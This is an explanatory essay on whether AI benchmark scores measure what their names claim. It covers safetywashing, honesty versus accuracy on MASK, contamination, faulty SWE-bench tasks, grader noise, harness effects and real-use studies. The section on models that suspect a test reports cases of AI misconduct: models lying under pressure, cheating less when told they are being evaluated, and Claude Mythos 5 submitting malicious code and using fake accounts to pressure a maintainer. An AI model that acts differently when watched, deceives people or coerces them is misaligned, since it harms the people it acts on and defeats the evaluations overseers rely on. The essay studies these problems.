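Misleading names do the most damage on safety benchmarks, because a developer who trusts an inflated score may release a model that deceives its users or helps someone build a weapon. An inflated maths score may lead a customer to buy the wrong model. Safety names can also be confusing because "honest" and "harmless" describe what a model tends to do, but many tests with such names use factual questions and so measure what it knows.

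Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks track models' general capabilities. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including GSM8K, put each benchmark's scores on a common scale, and calculated the first principal component, which is the direction in which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

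In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks correlated 0.675 with one another on average.

| Safety benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
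| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat a common misconception, and models with more factual knowledge repeat fewer of them. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and present a gain in knowledge as a gain in honesty, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

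Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recount in *The MASK Benchmark* that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had picked up more human misconceptions, but still larger models later reversed the trend. So what a benchmark measures can change as models change, even if its questions stay the same.

The choice of metric can also tie a benchmark to capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the same measure that ForecastBench uses for forecasts. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues split it into two terms:

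Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

Here c is the model's stated confidence and a(c) is how often it is right at that confidence. The first term is calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another always gives 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its score is better (lower), at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for a metric based on calibration error alone. The Brier score suits a forecasting benchmark, because forecasters should be accurate as well as calibrated, but it is a poor way to compare the calibration of different models.

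A high correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is misnamed. Any sound test of whether a model's answers are true will favor models that have learned more facts. The correlation does weaken the claim that a better score reflects safety work rather than a bigger model. A low correlation proves even less, because random scores would also correlate poorly with capability.

### One name for several things

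The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks in the same group were often near zero or negative. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, so the problem Ren and colleagues described persists. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

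BBQ, a widely used test of bias, may partly measure reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). For BBQ questions whose text does settle the answer, *Safetywashing* had reported a correlation of 0.77 with capability. The accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so readers may learn more about the model's reasoning than about its bias.

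Desai and colleagues accept that safety benchmarks can agree weakly without being flawed, because a word like "safety" may cover several different things. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers to eight safety benchmarks from up to 192 models and looked for a small number of underlying factors that would explain the differences between models. A single "safety" factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

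Refusal strictness is the clearest of them. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both score models higher for refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which scores models higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer can therefore raise a model's HarmBench score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, and averaging the two kinds of benchmark would hide the change. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

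The benchmarks' stated purposes did not reliably predict these groups. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are also supposed to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but Do-Not-Answer grouped with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench with a benchmark about health. HarmBench alone may measure several things. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), the preferred model of HarmBench has three separate factors, for standard requests, requests that come with context, and requests for copyrighted text. The number of factors is uncertain (one version of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis kept only two), but there is little support for treating safety as one quantity.

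### Separating honesty from accuracy

TruthfulQA can't distinguish sincerely repeating a myth from lying about what one knows, because it compares a model's answers only with the facts. The MASK benchmark also compares them with the answers the model gives when it has no reason to lie.

Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. They also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is a yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the position taken in each answer, and a program compares the positions. The model lies if its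 statement under pressure differs from its belief, and is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth.

| Neutral answer (B) | Answer under pressure (S) | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 5% | Yes | No |
| 8% | 8% | No | Yes |
| 8% | 11.4% | No | No, though the statement happens to be true |

Ren and colleagues need to assume only that a model's answers to neutral questions are stable enough for a departure from them to be meaningful. They don't need to assume that the model believes anything, which philosophers may doubt. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

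In early 2025, ten leading models lied on MASK at rates from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Newer models have replaced them, but the comparison across models is still useful. Among 27 models, training compute correlated 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. If MASK's honesty score were another measure of knowledge, both correlations would have been positive. The negative correlation does not show that scale makes models dishonest, because developers also trained these models in different ways.

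Ren and colleagues checked the scoring too. The automatic verdicts matched verdicts based on human labels in 86.4% of 150 examples. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, they also asked it whether its answer was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. The scoring is therefore accurate enough to distinguish 27% from 63%, but small differences between models may not mean much.

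The name "honesty" is still somewhat broader than what MASK tests. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that refused to answer anything would score 100%. No model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. MASK also leaves out lies of omission. According to a summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), some of MASK's prompts test whether a model will produce misinformation when asked to. A model that complies is helping its user deceive other people, but many people would call that obedience rather than dishonesty towards the user. The score is therefore good evidence about whether a model will assert things it "knows" to be false when given a reason to, but weaker evidence about whether it will deceive the person it is working for.

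### Models that suspect a test

MASK's prompts avoid names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe", because these placeholders can make a prompt look like a test. By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had become a serious problem for safety benchmarks. A test of conduct is supposed to show what a model does when it thinks the situation is real, which it can't do if the model recognises the test. Recognition matters less for a maths problem, which is equally hard either way, although a model that knows it is being tested may try harder.

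The difficulty can be put in a simple formula. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model takes the situation for a test, t its rate of misconduct in those runs, and r its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The benchmark then measures

m = q·t + (1 − q)·r

Most people who read the score want to know r. If q is close to 1, the score contains almost no information about it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that tried to directly change the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. Suppose that being told about a test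 has the same effect as suspecting one, so that Fable 5.2 cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test. The same benchmark score of 34% could then correspond to different rates of cheating in situations the model takes to be real. That rate would be 61% if the model had suspected a test in half of the ordinary runs, since (0.34 − 0.5 × 0.07) / 0.5 = 0.61, and 34% if it had never suspected one.

This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But other reports suggest that models commonly suspect a test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested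 to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

Researchers mostly estimate q by counting how often a model mentions the possibility of a test in its written reasoning, but this count has its own validity problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more such remarks from that model than from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. A model could also suspect a test without mentioning it, so the count could either overstate or understate suspicion.

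In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, though AISI (2026) reports that nobody came to harm. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it had rated the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low in its own automated tests. That rating did not rule out serious misconduct, though a single incident can't show that it was wrong, since a low rate is not zero.

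Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Its attacks are still some evidence of how it would treat real people, because it had reasoned the same way in the original incident, where the people were real. A model that too readily decides that nothing is real can do so at work as well as in a test. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

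Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model says it suspects a simulation. Good conduct is weaker evidence, because a model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason alone. For example, the newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or greater awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. Either would lower the rate of attacks, so the rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

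Evaluators can make tests more realistic, since inconsistent data or odd responses from software tools can reveal that a scenario is a test. They can also run each scenario with and without a hint that it is a test, as peralice did, and report the difference. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried a statistical check that flags models with an improbable pattern of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. They instructed models to behave with maximum caution on only some items of a HarmBench test, and the check caught at least 80% of these cases, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models. The check is less useful against a model that is extra careful on every item, because its pattern of answers may look normal. Detecting such a model requires a record of its earlier scores.

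Developers can also watch what models do in real use instead of inferring it from tests. OpenAI monitors its models during internal use. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

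## What can raise or lower a score apart from the ability?

A model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test, but most variation in scores that is unrelated to the ability has more ordinary causes. Several of these make a model look less able than it is.

| Cause | Usual effect on the score | How researchers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Raises it | Write new questions of the same kind, or check whether the model can recite the old ones |
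| Shortcuts in the questions | Raise it | Remove the information that a proper solution needs |
| Wrong answer keys and over-strict tests | Lower it | Have experts re-examine answers marked wrong |
| Tests that miss mistakes | Raise it | Have experts re-examine answers marked right |
| Noisy grading | Either, and shrinks differences | Grade the same answers again |
| Harness | Either | Run the same model in different software |
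| Selective reporting | Raises it | Compare with results from independent testers |

### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. One way to test for it is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones and see whether models do worse on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. Its new test, GSM1k, has over a thousand problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in difficulty, number of steps and size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the models most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have the largest drops. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Contamination therefore raised some scores, but it accounted for only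 a small part of most scores.

In the same year, researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates so that a program could swap in other names and numbers. The baker with four trays of twelve rolls might become one with seven trays of sixteen. All the models they tried did worse when the numbers changed. The models may have memorized the original problems, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so the drop probably overstates the effect of contamination.

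Both studies tested models that are now obsolete. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked directly for memorised text in three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to public software. For each repair, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt each model over 15 turns, changing its approach between turns, and another model to rate how much task-specific information the responses revealed. All three models reproduced exact details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced one task's description and its human-written repair. Claude output a programmer's comment word for word.

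This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from having seen them. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model had memorised, and a model that can recite a repair might also have been able to work it out. Comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after the end of its training would give a better estimate. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, mention one such comparison on a related benchmark, in which the model did better on the newer tasks. Contamination would produce the opposite result. But the sample was small, and the newer tasks may have been easier.

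Benchmark makers usually protect a test by keeping its questions secret. ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made of visual puzzles and games, has public tasks for practice, but its organisers report the best scores only on private and "semi-private" sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). However, outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue in a question that lets a model answer correctly without using the ability being tested. The standard example is SNLI, an older language benchmark in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program on the second sentences alone, and it was right about 67% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing. The people who wrote those sentences had often used words such as "nobody"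 to make them contradict the first, and the program had learned to associate such words with contradiction. A model that scores 70% on SNLI might therefore understand very little about how the two sentences relate.

The Apple researchers found a similar weakness when they added irrelevant remarks to word problems. In a problem about counting kiwis, they mentioned that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and several models subtracted five. Across such problems, accuracy fell by as much as 65%. Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, so a model can do well by using every number without understanding the problem.

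Coding benchmarks also have shortcuts. A copy of a software project normally includes its history, and if that history extends past the bug report, it contains the human fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes deleting the later history and cutting off network access before running a model.

Some bug reports in SWE-bench also suggest a solution. Aleithan and colleagues called this "solution leak" and thought it made the benchmark too easy. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest solutions and many projects ask for them. Both views seem right, depending on what the score is taken to show. Using a suggested solution is an ordinary part of maintaining software, but a model that does so has not shown that it can diagnose the bug.

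### The history of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, uses problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, and it has to change the code to fix the bug. A program then runs unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of the software. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The others already pass and are run again to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests and gets credit only if they all pass.

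The projects' own programmers had written these tests to check one particular repair, and other correct repairs sometimes failed them. Many bug reports were also too vague. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software developers review 1,699 of the problems, with three developers per problem, and kept 500. These 500 make up SWE-bench Verified, and announcements of new models soon routinely included scores on it.

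The benchmark covers a fairly narrow kind of programming. Brand and Denain report that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and that 87% are bug fixes. The reviewers had estimated that 91% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. To look for remaining faults, Brand and Denain checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that the five best systems of the time had all failed. They judged 14 invalid and estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. They thought near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models could repair small and medium problems in Python projects.

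By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures, so it selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool for checking code, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so a model can solve the problem and still fail by naming the function something else. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy was based on a repair that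 fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. This is not a strict maximum, because OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and models solved some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter named `edit_only`. Although the task description does not explicitly ask for it, GPT-5.2's written reasoning refers to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1.

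Contamination and over-strict tests can therefore partly cancel out in the average score while making comparisons between models less accurate. Two models may be equally good at repairing software, but the one that has memorized more of Django's history will pass more of the over-strict tests. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. It stopped reporting the score and advised other companies to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

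That conclusion is convincing for small differences near the top, but not for the benchmark's whole history. Every model was graded with the same faulty tests, so the faults can't explain why Claude 3.7 scored 70.2% when GPT-4o had reached only 33.2%. Contamination may explain part of that gap, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it.

The audit also suggests why the earlier estimate of 5–10% was too low. Brand and Denain concentrated on tasks that no leading system had solved, so they could have missed faulty tasks that a system had solved from memory. OpenAI's count is probably incomplete too, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that are too lenient.

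OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. It had found less contamination there when it questioned models in the same way, and no model could recite a complete repair. Within eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported serious faults in this benchmark too. A first automatic check flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

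This time the engineers also reported many faults that raise scores. They chose low-coverage tests, which accept incomplete repairs, as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. Broken tasks therefore appear to raise scores as well as lower them, and the scores themselves support this. If 30% of the tasks were broken and every broken task rejected the model's work, no model could score above 70%. A score of 80.3% means that at least ten points came from broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or memory.

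Tests for coding tasks are hard to get right because stricter tests reject more correct solutions and looser ones accept more incorrect solutions. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models over tasks collected from old projects.

### Wrong answer keys near the top of the scale

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also lower a score. If 5% of the stored answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

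If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers a share p of the questions correctly will score 0.95p. This assumes that the wrong keys are spread evenly across the questions it gets right and wrong, and that its mistakes never match them.

| Correct answers | Score | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that are actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.0% | 24.0% | 17% |
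| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 9.8% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 6.0% | 83% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

An answer key that is wrong on 5% of questions does little harm in the middle of the scale. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly still scores 9.5 points higher than one that answers 80% correctly. Near the top, most of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. A model that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its mistakes, but the share of its answers marked wrong falls only from 6.9% to about 6%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 95% is about 0.7 points, so noise could easily hide the improvement.

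If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, so a weaker model can rank above a perfect one. For example, a model that correctly answers 98% of the correctly keyed questions and has memorised half of the wrong keys scores 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 50%, or 95.6%.

Benchmark makers can correct the answer key, using strong models' answers to find questions where the key may be wrong. But checking only the answers marked wrong introduces a bias, because it finds errors that lower scores and misses those that give wrong answers full marks.

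### Noisy grading

Many tasks have no stored answer to compare against, so a language model grades the work. That model may grade the same work differently at different times.

Dan Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* (2026) examined how consistent the grading is on Senior SWE-Bench, which is meant to measure whether a model writes code as well as an experienced engineer. To count as a "tasteful solve", a solution must reach a cut-off on a list of quality criteria and be less than twice as long as a reference solution. Luu had a coding agent repeat the grading ten times for the published results of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, using the same grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The new verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time, and the official verdict differed from the grader's typical verdict 21% of the time.

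Nearly all of this variation came from one criterion, which compares the taste of the solution with that of the reference. Verdicts on that criterion changed 32% of the time, compared with 3% for the task-specific criteria. These rates fit a grader that is fairly consistent about concrete requirements and much less consistent about style.

Random errors of this kind can raise low scores and shrink the differences between models. Suppose a grader misjudges 21% of correct answers and 21% of incorrect ones. A model that solves 10% of the tasks will then score 0.10 × 0.79 + 0.90 × 0.21, or about 27%, and one that solves 30% will score about 38%. The true difference of 20 points has shrunk to less than 12. Luu does not report the error rate in each direction, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

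The choice of grader matters even more. When Luu used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the same work, fewer than half as many of each model's solutions passed. Luu does not claim to know which grader is more accurate. Comparing both graders' results with the judgements of experienced engineers would help to settle this.

The limits on code length add to the noise in the scores. On one task, GLM-5.2 passed with 121 lines of code, compared with 61 in the reference solution, and would have failed with one more line. On another, the reference solution changes just one line. Claude Opus 4.7 made what looks like the same change but spread it over several lines for readability, and failed. Each model also attempted each task only once. People still shared a leaderboard on which two models scored 25.0% and 24.4%, a difference that Luu rightly treats as meaningless.

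Luu's exercise covers two models on one benchmark, so the 23% may not be typical of model graders. Agreement may be much higher where the criteria are concrete. But regrading a sample of answers takes little work, and without it a reader can't tell how much of a small difference between scores comes from the grader.

### The harness

A harness is the software, tools and instructions around a model while it takes a test. The clearest evidence of how much a harness can affect scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games played on a small grid without instructions. A model has to find out by experiment what its actions do and what the goal is, and its score is higher if it needs fewer actions compared with people.

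In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the difficulty to the official harness. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and left only its past moves and brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest parts too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest parts instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

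ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied that a common setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize later decided to publish results from both the standard harness and the adapted one. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness preserves hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

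| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

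The 100% is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can learn games of this kind, because the adapted harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning available but leaves it to work out the rules. The 70.3% measures how well the model learns when it has to write down whatever it will need later, so it doesn't show that the model can't learn the remaining games. A chess player who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, even if they understood the game well.

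Keeping good notes may still be part of the ability ARC Prize wants to measure. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with fully general intelligence should be able to succeed in the standard harness. For someone choosing a product, the adapted score is usually more relevant if the product uses the same memory features. Even a perfect score is narrow evidence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

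Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison more consistent, but the harness can still favor some models. Deleting private reasoning will do more harm to a model trained to rely on it. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard harness, 81.2%, eleven points above GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.7% and Astra at 100%. The table doesn't list the harness, but these figures can't come from the standard one, so which model does better on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the setup.

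The harness also affects scores outside games. On SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain report that a custom harness raised Claude 3.7 from 62.3% to 70.2%, and that a different one raised GPT-4o from 23% to 33.2%. DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with Brand and Denain's own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another harness. Some models had trouble using the tools provided, and a failed tool call could make them fail the task even if they were able to fix the bug.

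### Selective reporting

A developer can usually choose among several harnesses, effort settings and runs, and it has a commercial reason to publish the best result. This selection can raise the published score even if every result is genuine. If repeated runs of a model vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five will typically be about 2.3 points above the model's true average.

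The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows a larger effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW itself, compared this with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's score came from the adapted harness, while Sol's came from the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement, but one of 55 points instead of 92. Readers could discover the difference because ARC Prize had published Astra's results in both harnesses on the day of the launch.

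## Do higher scores mean better results in real use?

A benchmark can have clean questions, a correct answer key and a fair harness, and still be a poor guide to how well a model performs in real use. To test this, researchers have to compare benchmark scores with results in real use, such as whether programmers accept the model's code or patients go to the right hospital department. These studies are slow and expensive because they need real people, and newer models have usually replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear.

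A score can predict real results in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, a model that repairs 60% of the bugs in a benchmark also repairs about 60% of the bugs people give it. In the weak sense, a model with a higher score does better in real use than a model with a lower score, even if both do worse than their scores suggest. Three studies from early 2026, on programming, medicine and laboratory biology, provide good evidence that scores do not predict results in the strong sense, but much less evidence about whether they do in the weak sense.

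### Code that maintainers would accept

SWE-bench Verified judges code changes by automated tests, whereas in a real software project the maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official code. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. The tests did so for only one of the 27 bugs involved.

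The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, as they would in their normal work. METR also gave them 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had all merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so even good work often fails a single review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's change for 34% of the tasks, the model's adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%.

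After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7 points). METR summarises this as roughly half of the passing changes not being good enough to merge, though the averages suggest a slightly lower share. The models passed the tests in about 56% of attempts, so a 24-point drop means maintainers would reject about 43% of the passing changes. Without the adjustment for the human repairs, the share they would reject is over 60%.

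The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. Suppose that 40% of a model's changes are good, and that maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They will accept 0.40 × 0.68 + 0.60 × 0.10, or about 33%, of all the changes, and the adjusted rate will be 49% instead of the correct 40%. The adjusted rate could also be too low, because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human repairs from their own projects and treated them more kindly.

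Some of the rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the software or failed to fix the bug, even though they had passed the tests. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half their scores on the automated tests.

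METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, while a human contributor normally gets feedback and revises. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems. It also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but this evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR looked only at models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. METR recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

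### A benchmark based on maintainers' standards

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed the FrontierCode benchmark to reflect maintainers' judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer lists criteria for a good solution. Some are blockers, which would stop the maintainer from merging the change if they weren't met, and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. Other criteria, such as readability, add to the score only if the solution meets all the blockers.

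In one task, a model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if another programmer later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. Claude's solution failed because a solution had to use the function for the whole warning to pass.

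Models must often write their own tests, and FrontierCode checks these too by running them on the original, unfixed code. Tests that pass on that code can't detect the bug.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a bug report mentions a fault in one part of the program and a similar part has the same fault, a thorough programmer fixes both.

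| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

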